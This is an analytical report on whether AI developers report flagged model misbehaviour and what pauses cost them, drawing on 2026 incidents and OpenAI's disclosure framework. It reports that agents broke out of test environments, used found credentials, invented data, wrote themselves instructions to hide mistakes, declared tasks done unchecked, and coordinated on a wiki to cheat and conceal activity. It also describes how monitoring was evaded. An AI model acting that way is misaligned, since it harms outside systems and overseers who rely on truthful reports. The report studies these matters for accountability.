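# Incentives for AI developers to report flagged model behaviour when a report can trigger a costly pause

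## How does flagged model behaviour lead to a report or a pause?

Companies that build advanced AI models monitor them for unintended behaviour during training and use. This has become more necessary with agents, which are models that run commands, browse the web and execute their own code for hours with little supervision. An agent may break out of its closed environment or use a password it finds. When monitoring catches something like this, the developer usually decides alone whether to stop work and whether to tell anyone outside the company. Telling someone can lead to lawsuits and a halt to training or release while rivals continue. A developer that says nothing avoids these consequences unless the matter comes out some other way.

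The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the most capable level. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that these companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release, with little outside scrutiny. Some models may never be released. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

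### The path of one flag

A flag is an alert, from an automated monitor or a person, that a model may have behaved in an unintended or dangerous way. Staff triage the flag, quickly deciding whether it deserves attention. Investigators then confirm or dismiss it, managers decide whether to pause work on the model, and the company decides whom to tell.

The early part of this path is clearest at OpenAI, which has published its procedure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These investigators check the model's actions and readable reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30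 minutes. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

The person who judges a flag can also be the one waiting for the model's result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents that halts a single session and alerts the employee using it, who may resume the work if the alarm was false.

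A hypothetical case shows how a false alarm, an incident and misalignment differ. A developer is training a model on programming tasks in a sealed environment, and a monitor flags a connection to an outside address. In the first version, the address belongs to the company's own store of software packages, which a colleague connected the day before. The flag is a false alarm, meaning that investigation found it harmless or mistaken. In the second version, someone misconfigured the network, the model had been told that every machine it could reach was part of the exercise, and it copied files from a university's server. This is an incident, meaning flagged behaviour that investigation has confirmed, though most of the fault lies with the configuration. In the third version, the model's instructions forbade outside connections, but it found a flaw in the environment and fetched the answers to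 its tasks from the university. This incident is also a case of misalignment, because the model pursued aims, or used means, that its developer did not intend.

Suppose it was the flaw and the stolen answers. The company stops the training run for four days to repair the enclosure. This is a pause, which is any halt to a model's training, internal use, testing or release, whether the developer chooses it or an authority orders it. The company also writes to the university. This is a report, because it tells a body outside the company about a flag or an incident. A week later the company posts an account on its website, which is a public disclosure, a report that anyone can read. The company could take any of these steps without the others. For example, it could repair the enclosure and tell nobody, or write to the university and let the run continue.

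Other definitions of "incident" are narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, which limits "incident" to events that lead to harm (to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment) and uses "hazard" for events that plausibly could. If the model had opened the connection and taken nothing, the event would be a hazard under the OECD's definition.

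A faulty set-up is harder to tell from a misaligned model in practice than in an invented case. Delaney and colleagues separate misbehaviour from bugs by asking whether the model intentionally pursued goals contrary to its developer's, but a log may not show intention. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged three break-ins by its models to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the diagnosis, and in a subsequent assessment Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. An engineer can fix a faulty set-up by closing a network port in an afternoon, whereas misalignment casts doubt on the model itself and perhaps on its successors. A developer therefore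 has reason to prefer the milder diagnosis, although Anthropic revised its own in public and against its interest.

### Looking, investigating, reporting

Incentives can distort three of a developer's decisions: whether to monitor a model or let an outsider do so, whether to investigate what monitoring turns up, and whether to report what the investigation confirms. The first two determine how much there is to report, though public argument tends to focus on the third.

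Suppose, for illustration, that monitors cover 60% of a model's activity and flag 80% of the misbehaviour in that part. Staff investigate half of those flags properly and always reach the right conclusion when they do. Managers report 90% of confirmed incidents. Outsiders then hear of about 22% of the model's misbehaviour (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). A law that forced managers to report every confirmed incident would raise this only to 24%. If the same law led the company to halve the share of activity it monitors, the figure would fall to 12%.

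A company can thus comply fully with a duty to report known incidents, yet report nothing, by never looking for them. Monitoring has had gaps in practice. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training run in which a model used tools. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of its test transcripts. When it went through 141,006 test runs in July 2026, it found the three break-ins, the earliest from April. Neither company's account gives any sign that it looked away on purpose, and the computing power that monitoring requires could explain the gaps. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. But an outsider cannot tell whether a company limited its monitoring to save resources or to avoid finding incidents, because neither motive leaves a trace.

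Whether to let outsiders review its systems is part of the developer's same decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier that year by METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. A developer that admits reviewers learns what its monitoring misses, but people outside the company then know about it too.

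The decision whether to investigate is even less visible, because often one tired reviewer makes it by closing a ticket. Anthropic writes that by spring 2026 its automated checks on training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) were flagging problems faster than people could judge or fix them. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These flags concerned the tasks rather than the model's own conduct, but the same mechanism applies to flags about conduct. Once a reviewer closes a flag as a false alarm, it never becomes an incident, so nobody has to decide whether to report it.

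Investigation also depends on records. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep full logs of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the exact model version and the tools it used. They recommend storing these records for a default period and extending it if an investigation requires. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Without a log, the developer can't resolve an ambiguous flag.

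### Who receives a report

A report can go to four kinds of recipient, and the choice matters almost as much as the choice to report at all.

The affected third party usually needs the report soonest, since it may have passwords to change. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Two of them had not noticed anything until Anthropic wrote to them, and the company was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

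A regulator can receive details in confidence that a company would never publish, and can compare companies with one another. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Ezell and colleagues argue that the regulator may lack the expertise to analyse what it receives confidentially, and that nothing ensures its private findings lead to public accountability. A flag may also reach a regulator indirectly, through the periodic risk reports that are the main focus of Delaney and colleagues. In these reports, a developer sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use internally. Delaney and colleagues argue that a significant and unforeseen incident should prompt a new report, within 14 days if the incident seriously undermines the old one.

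Other developers want technical detail, because they may have the same problem. Public disclosure reaches all of these readers at once, but it also reaches plaintiffs, journalists and attackers. Delaney and colleagues propose publishing a summary of model misbehaviour, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and keeping information about defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex. They also say that whoever decides on the redactions should consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

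A developer does not fully control whether a report is made or a pause follows, because someone else may report first. This apparently happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon to the Trump administration about a jailbreak, a trick by which users get past a model's safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026), and the company switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Access returned at the end of the month, after two weeks of work between the government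 and the company, according to Fortune (2026). The reported trigger was a weakness that users could exploit, not something a model did unprompted.

### What a pause can stop

Pauses differ in what stops and in who has the power to stop it.

| What stops | Who can stop it | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The developer, down to the teams on call | OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold in August |
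| Internal use | The developer | OpenAI withdrew a long-running agent from its own staff, then restored limited access |
| External testing | The developer, by withholding the model; the tester, by ending its own runs | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models |
| Release or public access | The developer; a government with the legal power | The Commerce Department's June order, which Fortune reported |
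| All training of the most capable models | Each developer, for its own models | OpenAI stopped in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times |

Developers chose to make all the training halts in this table themselves, and the one government order concerned access to finished models. No company can make its rivals pause, and Anthropic believes a pause across the whole field would require verifiable coordination between government and industry.

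### Why near misses are worth reporting

A model that escapes its containment without harming anyone is a near miss, and it may still matter to people other than its developer. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare have formal systems for collecting near misses as well as accidents, because both reveal causes that investigators can then remove. AI has no equivalent system. Its public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they lack the logs that would explain a failure and seldom include near misses that happen inside a company.

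A further reason is particular to AI. Delaney and colleagues argue that egregious misalignment in any frontier model, even another company's, is evidence about how hard alignment is in general, because the suspected causes (such as rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted) are not specific to one company's methods. They want each developer to explain why it does not expect the same behaviour from its own models. They also want companies to set a low threshold for logging misbehaviour internally, to catch warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. A low threshold lets in a lot of noise, which may be why they ask developers to state how often their monitors raise false alarms and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch.

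The best evidence that one company's report helps another comes from July 2026. On the 21st, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on the 23rd, and by the next day it had found all three break-ins by its own models. The disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look even though the causes differed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used a connection that someone left open by mistake. This is a single case, and it was not a near miss, because the event OpenAI disclosed did real damage. But a harmless escape would also have raised the question of whether other companies' test environments were secure.

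Such a report mostly benefits other developers and the public, while the company that makes it bears the cost. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of what they find, and that uncertainty about legal liability discourages them further.

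## What have developers disclosed, and what did they hold back?

Developers disclosed serious incidents in 2026 even though most of the resulting harm fell on them. In several cases someone outside the company already knew, and OpenAI kept one episode quiet until reporters and independent researchers published it. The table gives the order of events, with a dash where information is missing. The rows on Meta, Google and Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme) have too many gaps to be strong evidence.

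| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the affected party or a government | When the public learned | Who made it known first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | — | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki | May to July | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | — | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
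| OpenAI agents and the Australian Medicare portal | June | — | Government, 10 September | — | — |
| OpenAI models in tests by Irregular | — | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | 4 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI), from the institute | The institute is itself a government body | 4 August | The institute and OpenAI, on the same day |
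| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Two of the three by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta's August case | — | — | — | Months after the event | Meta |
| Google | May | — | — | September | The press, then Google |

How long an incident takes to become public depends on how well the company was looking for it and, once it is found, on when the company decides to publish. Anthropic's fourth case took about eight months to become public, but the company had known of it for at most 40 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* does not separate the delay before discovery from the delay before publication when it writes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported incidents months after they happened.

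### How the cases came to light

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a date that Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* also gives. By then, OpenAI could have kept its role secret only if Hugging Face never identified the attacker. Its quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed.

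When OpenAI "knew" is also debatable, because the company had evidence that nobody there had confirmed as an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the same technical report, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

OpenAI learned of two more incidents from organisations that were testing its models. Irregular, a security company that runs hacking tests for several developers, told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a faulty set-up had left the test environment connected to the internet. On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests. AISI counted 19 such events, two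 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. OpenAI (2026) published both cases on 4 August, and AISI published its own account the same day. Anthropic has since written that an incident in AISI's account involved its model Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI could hardly have kept the AISI case secret, because AISI had its own records and was prepared to publish them.

Anthropic was under less pressure when it disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July, since it had found them in its own records and two of the victims had noticed nothing. One outside company, Irregular, could have known, because the models had reached the internet from its test environment, according to an August letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. OpenAI writes that Irregular also communicated about related incidents at other developers. But Anthropic started its search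 six days before Irregular alerted OpenAI, so it does not seem to have acted because Irregular was about to disclose the break-ins.

A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones, but there was a fourth. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also got into outside systems during a test in January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company missed a set of test sessions in its first review and identified them only in August. Anthropic notified the affected parties and gave the public few details.

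OpenAI has also disclosed trouble that outsiders had little chance of discovering. In July it described in detail how it had withdrawn a long-running agent from its own staff while it built new safeguards. The disclosure brought both praise and criticism that OpenAI would not have received if it had kept quiet. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for telling people about it. He then discussed the possibility that the models were fundamentally misaligned, and called the behaviour the most classic alignment failure of all.

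The table lists nine public incidents. It omits those that stayed secret, and nobody outside the companies can say how many there are, so the total could be ten or several hundred. The missing incidents probably differ from the listed ones. Most of the listed incidents involved computers belonging to someone other than the developer, so a victim, tester or researcher had a chance to notice. When a model deceives its developer inside a closed training run, outsiders learn of it only if someone at the company tells them.

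The table probably also understates the average delay, because it can't include incidents that haven't come to light yet. An incident from May 2026 that comes to light in 2028 would have a longer delay than any case here. The number of rows is also a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI has five and Google has one, but this may be because OpenAI's models misbehave more often, because more people were looking for its agents after July, or because OpenAI tells the public more than Google does.

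### The German wiki

The best-documented case of a developer deciding not to disclose involves DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups. Estimates of the number of posts range from 15,000 to 18,000.

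Researchers, not OpenAI, made this public. A group that included Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The group shared its report with Reuters, and both published on 4 September. The link to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a connection with the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

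Those visits suggest that OpenAI already knew. The Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, contains separate allegations about how the company handled reporting the episode and investigating further. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

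An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, and said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that break-in. The company said it could not respond to the researchers' findings because it had not seen the document. The next day it confirmed on X that the episode had happened.

OpenAI did not say when it had found out. Satter wrote in a follow-up that the company did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited until after the story to discuss the matter publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. That is a more serious charge than the one Reuters published on 4 September, and it rests on Fortune's summary of the reporting.

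OpenAI's own explanation settles the first allegation fairly well. The company said it chose not to disclose the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, as Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes it, so it must have known about the episode when it made that choice. The allegation about the lawyers remains unresolved, since it comes from four unnamed people and the company denies it.

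The choice depended on a distinction between security incidents and misalignment. OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face break-in under a traditional security procedure but treated the wiki as one more instance of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction, because the break-in compromised another company's security, while OpenAI saw the wiki posts more as a result for its researchers to study. The article adds that the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, do not clearly cover a case like the wiki.

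The researchers found attempts to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. Even if OpenAI was right that this was not a security matter, that is a poor guide to who needed to know. Protecting victims did not require prompt disclosure, because the vandalised wiki was mostly abandoned. But other developers and regulators want to know whether agents coordinate with one another and conceal it, and the wiki was some of the best evidence available. Its similarity to earlier cases was also a reason to publish, because repeated cases help show how common the behaviour is.

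The label also mattered inside OpenAI, which had an established procedure for security incidents but no rule for when misalignment had to be made public. Anthropic's milder diagnosis had been an operational failure, but at OpenAI misalignment required the least disclosure, even though it reflects worse on the model.

The wiki was not the only incident to be acknowledged late. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that OpenAI has admitted to some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

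### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, it said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing misalignment. It published its own standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company said its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes it as saying it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model).

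Under the framework, any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment and ask the company to publish it. The safety and alignment teams review the flag and try to establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether the case needs further investigation. Technical staff decide whether to disclose it, and an employee who disagrees with a refusal can take it to senior leadership.

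The reviewers put each case on one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) give the deadlines in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track, for complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, has no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue an initial notice during such an investigation, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the third track.

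OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. It does not commit to publishing every unusual output, but says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how much a case matters. It looks for cases that reveal a weakness in safeguards, challenge assumptions about how models behave or may help other developers anticipate a problem. It will also publish before it has fully corrected the behaviour, which removes a common reason for delay. Each report covers what happened, any resulting harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

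OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, notes that all six concern unreleased research models or training runs.

- An unreleased model from the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries that it writes for itself during long tasks. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- While in training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
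- A model that was looking for earnings figures found an exposed API key (a credential for an online service) and used it without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting services so that they could cite them as sources, and did not ask the user first. This happened in October 2025 and again in January 2026.
- Models in separate training runs passed requests and answers to one another through OpenAI's internal software store.
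- In April 2026, agents that were filling in a workbook together put it on the public internet, although their instructions limited them to local files.

OpenAI describes the six as behaviour it observed in the last six months, which seems at odds with an event in October 2025. "Observed" probably means "noticed". Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of one of the uploads and of the exposed key to 25 May 2026, of Sol's instructions to 9 July, and of the Astra-family summaries to 9 August. OpenAI therefore took 114 days to publish the first two cases, 69 days to publish the third and 38 days to publish the fourth. If it had applied its new limit of 12 business days from discovery, it would have published the Astra-family case by about 25 August, before it started to release GPT-6 Astra in September.

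### Who decides what qualifies

OpenAI alone decides what its framework covers. No outsider sees the flags it declines to publish, and an employee's appeal ends with senior leadership. If Reuters is right, the wiki episode stayed hidden at roughly that level. The cases that would damage the company most, such as a break-in at another firm, are also the most likely to go on the track without a deadline.

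The first six reports do not remove this suspicion. They are unflattering, but none describes anything nearly as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. According to CNA, OpenAI said that the reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about and did not reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers. It also warned readers not to infer from them how often misalignment occurs. That warning is fair, but it means outsiders can't use the reports to tell whether the problem is growing.

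There are some good reasons to let the company choose. Somebody has to separate the cases worth reading from thousands of trivial ones, and OpenAI's staff have the logs and know the systems. An outside panel would depend on them for information anyway. The employees' right to flag a case is also more useful than it may seem. Whenever managers turn down a flag, at least one employee thought the public should know about the case, and the wiki story shows that OpenAI's staff do talk to reporters. Those employees, and everyone else, can hold the company to its published rules.

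If the framework had been in force in August and an employee had flagged the wiki posts, disclosure would have been more likely but not guaranteed. The rules would have covered the episode because OpenAI itself classed it as misalignment, and the company could no longer have excused its silence by saying that there was no security incident. But the reviewers could have put the case on the slow track because it involved someone else's website. They could also have decided that it added too little to what OpenAI had already published.

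OpenAI concedes some of this. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard exists. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. In the meantime, it could answer part of the objection with little effort by publishing how many cases its employees flagged and how many of those it decided not to disclose.

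### Anthropic's share-offering filing

Investors became a new audience for Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026, when the company filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that four of its models gained access to real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report, calls these failures "previously undisclosed", and Hindustan Times (2026) repeats the claim. If they were right, Anthropic would have concealed further break-ins in the same months that it was publishing others.

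The four cases in the prospectus were probably already public. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three models in July (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model), and in September it added a fourth, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The cause also matches, since Anthropic attributes the four cases to a testing partner's environment that stayed connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic also told investors that it had suspended some security tests and paused riskier training environments, as it had already announced on 31 August. The AISI case does not fit the description, because AISI gave the models internet access on purpose. The prospectus does not name the outside organisations, so the match is not proven.

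Some of the detail appears to be new. In one of the four cases, an early version of a model kept working at an impossible task, used a stored password to gain administrator access to an outside system, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. This sounds like the January incident with the early Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had said very little about in September. Readers of the September announcement would have known that a model had got into outside systems, but probably not that it had opened someone's personal data.

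Anthropic revealed one new incident that week, separately from the prospectus. The day before the filing became public, it announced that Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorisation to access voter counts from the US state of Georgia. The counts were aggregate figures already publicly available.

A prospectus gives a company a reason to disclose problems that it usually has an incentive to keep quiet about. Investors expect a company about to list to describe the risks to its business, and it could face consequences if they discover that it left out a serious one. Anthropic devoted 94 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. It told investors that models across the industry, including its own, had evaded network restrictions, granted themselves permissions and declared tasks finished without checking the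 results. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and warned that such pauses could limit revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

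## What does a pause cost a developer?

A two-week delay to a new model might cost Anthropic $2 million or $2 billion, depending mostly on what its customers do during the delay. No developer appears to have published its own figure. A pause can also leave computing capacity idle, shrink a lead over rivals, unsettle investors and tie up staff. Outsiders can usually tell that a pause has costs but not how large they are, though Anthropic's share-offering filing of October 2026 made some of them easier to estimate.

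### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed seven pauses between July and November 2026, and five of them followed flagged behaviour at least in part.

| Developer and date of disclosure | What stopped | How long | Stated cause | Followed flagged behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Staff use of a long-running model | Not stated | The model got around its restrictions | Yes |
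| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Partly |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Incidents disclosed in July | Yes |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training of the latest models | About six days | Agents' conduct on US government websites | Yes |
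| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Yes |
| Anthropic, 26 October | Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month | Protection against theft | No |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and better alignment | No |

The August pause had mixed causes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made the work more urgent. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pause development at that level, so a pause would have been due even if no agent had misbehaved. OpenAI continued smaller training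 runs during the pause and, according to its *Path to Astra*, restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

OpenAI announced its September training pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. The Straits Times reported that training resumed on 1 October. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI stopped a release rather than training, and gave no date for it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

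Anthropic's summer pause covered only some of its AI training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, while some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company also briefly paused its own tests of unreleased models.

The last two rows of the table probably describe a single delay, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues. In the October filing, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for more than a month. News reports treated this as a pause that had already happened, but the wording also fits a decision to move a start date from November to January, which chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November. The filing and the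 announcement both concern pre-training and give the same main reason, to stop anyone stealing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). Amodei added alignment as a second reason.

Amodei says that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the November delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts think they are overblown (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, but Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

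### Computing capacity and staff

A developer pays for the chips it has reserved for training even when it isn't training. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business is doing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. One group of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, two weeks would cost about $1.4 billion and six weeks about $4.3 billion.

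Anthropic would waste those sums only if all the machines sat idle, which is unlikely. A developer can often use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. OpenAI trained smaller models during its August pause, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the present delay. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic needs more capacity than it has under contract, so it should quickly find other uses for spare chips. If a tenth of the SpaceXAI capacity went unused for two weeks, the waste would be about $140 million, though the one-tenth figure is a guess.

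The evidence on staff is better. During the summer pause, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). They made up just under 3% of a workforce that Mowshowitz puts at about 5,300. Axios also reports that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to feature work. Nolan reports that the company has since moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

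The cost of taking engineers off product work is unknown, because nobody outside the company can estimate the value of the features they would have built. Some of this cost also doesn't come from the pause, since a company that wants to protect its model weights must assign engineers to the job whether or not training stops while they do it.

### A rough estimate of delayed revenue

Besides warning that pauses could limit revenue, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. It also warns that its directors' duty to weigh the public benefit may conflict with financial performance and lower the value of the shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On the other hand, Anthropic says that failing to manage AI safety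 risks could harm its brand and results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Companies put almost anything that might go wrong into this part of a prospectus, so the warnings show that a costly pause is possible but give little indication of how much it would cost.

Given five assumptions, the filing and related figures allow a rough calculation of the revenue that a two-week delay would defer.

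- Without the new model, Anthropic's sales stay at the level of the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for that quarter, or about $183 million a day.
- Models already on sale keep selling at the same price, because a training pause does not touch them.
- A two-week pause delays the new model's release by exactly two weeks.
- The new model would raise total sales by 20% from its first day.
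- Its successor still arrives on the original date, so the lost two weeks do not come back at the end of the model's life.

The deferred revenue is then $183 million × 20% × 14 days, or about $511 million. What Anthropic finally loses depends on its customers.

| What customers do | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Save up the extra work and buy it when the model arrives | $2 million |
| Never do the extra work | $511 million |
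| Never do it, and take 5% of existing sales to a rival for six months | $2.2 billion |

If customers wait, Anthropic loses only two weeks' interest on the deferred revenue. The rate used here is 8.5% a year, roughly the yield Mowshowitz reports on Anthropic's junior debt. If some customers leave, Anthropic loses about $1.7 billion in existing sales (5% of $183 million a day for 182 days), far more than the deferred revenue.

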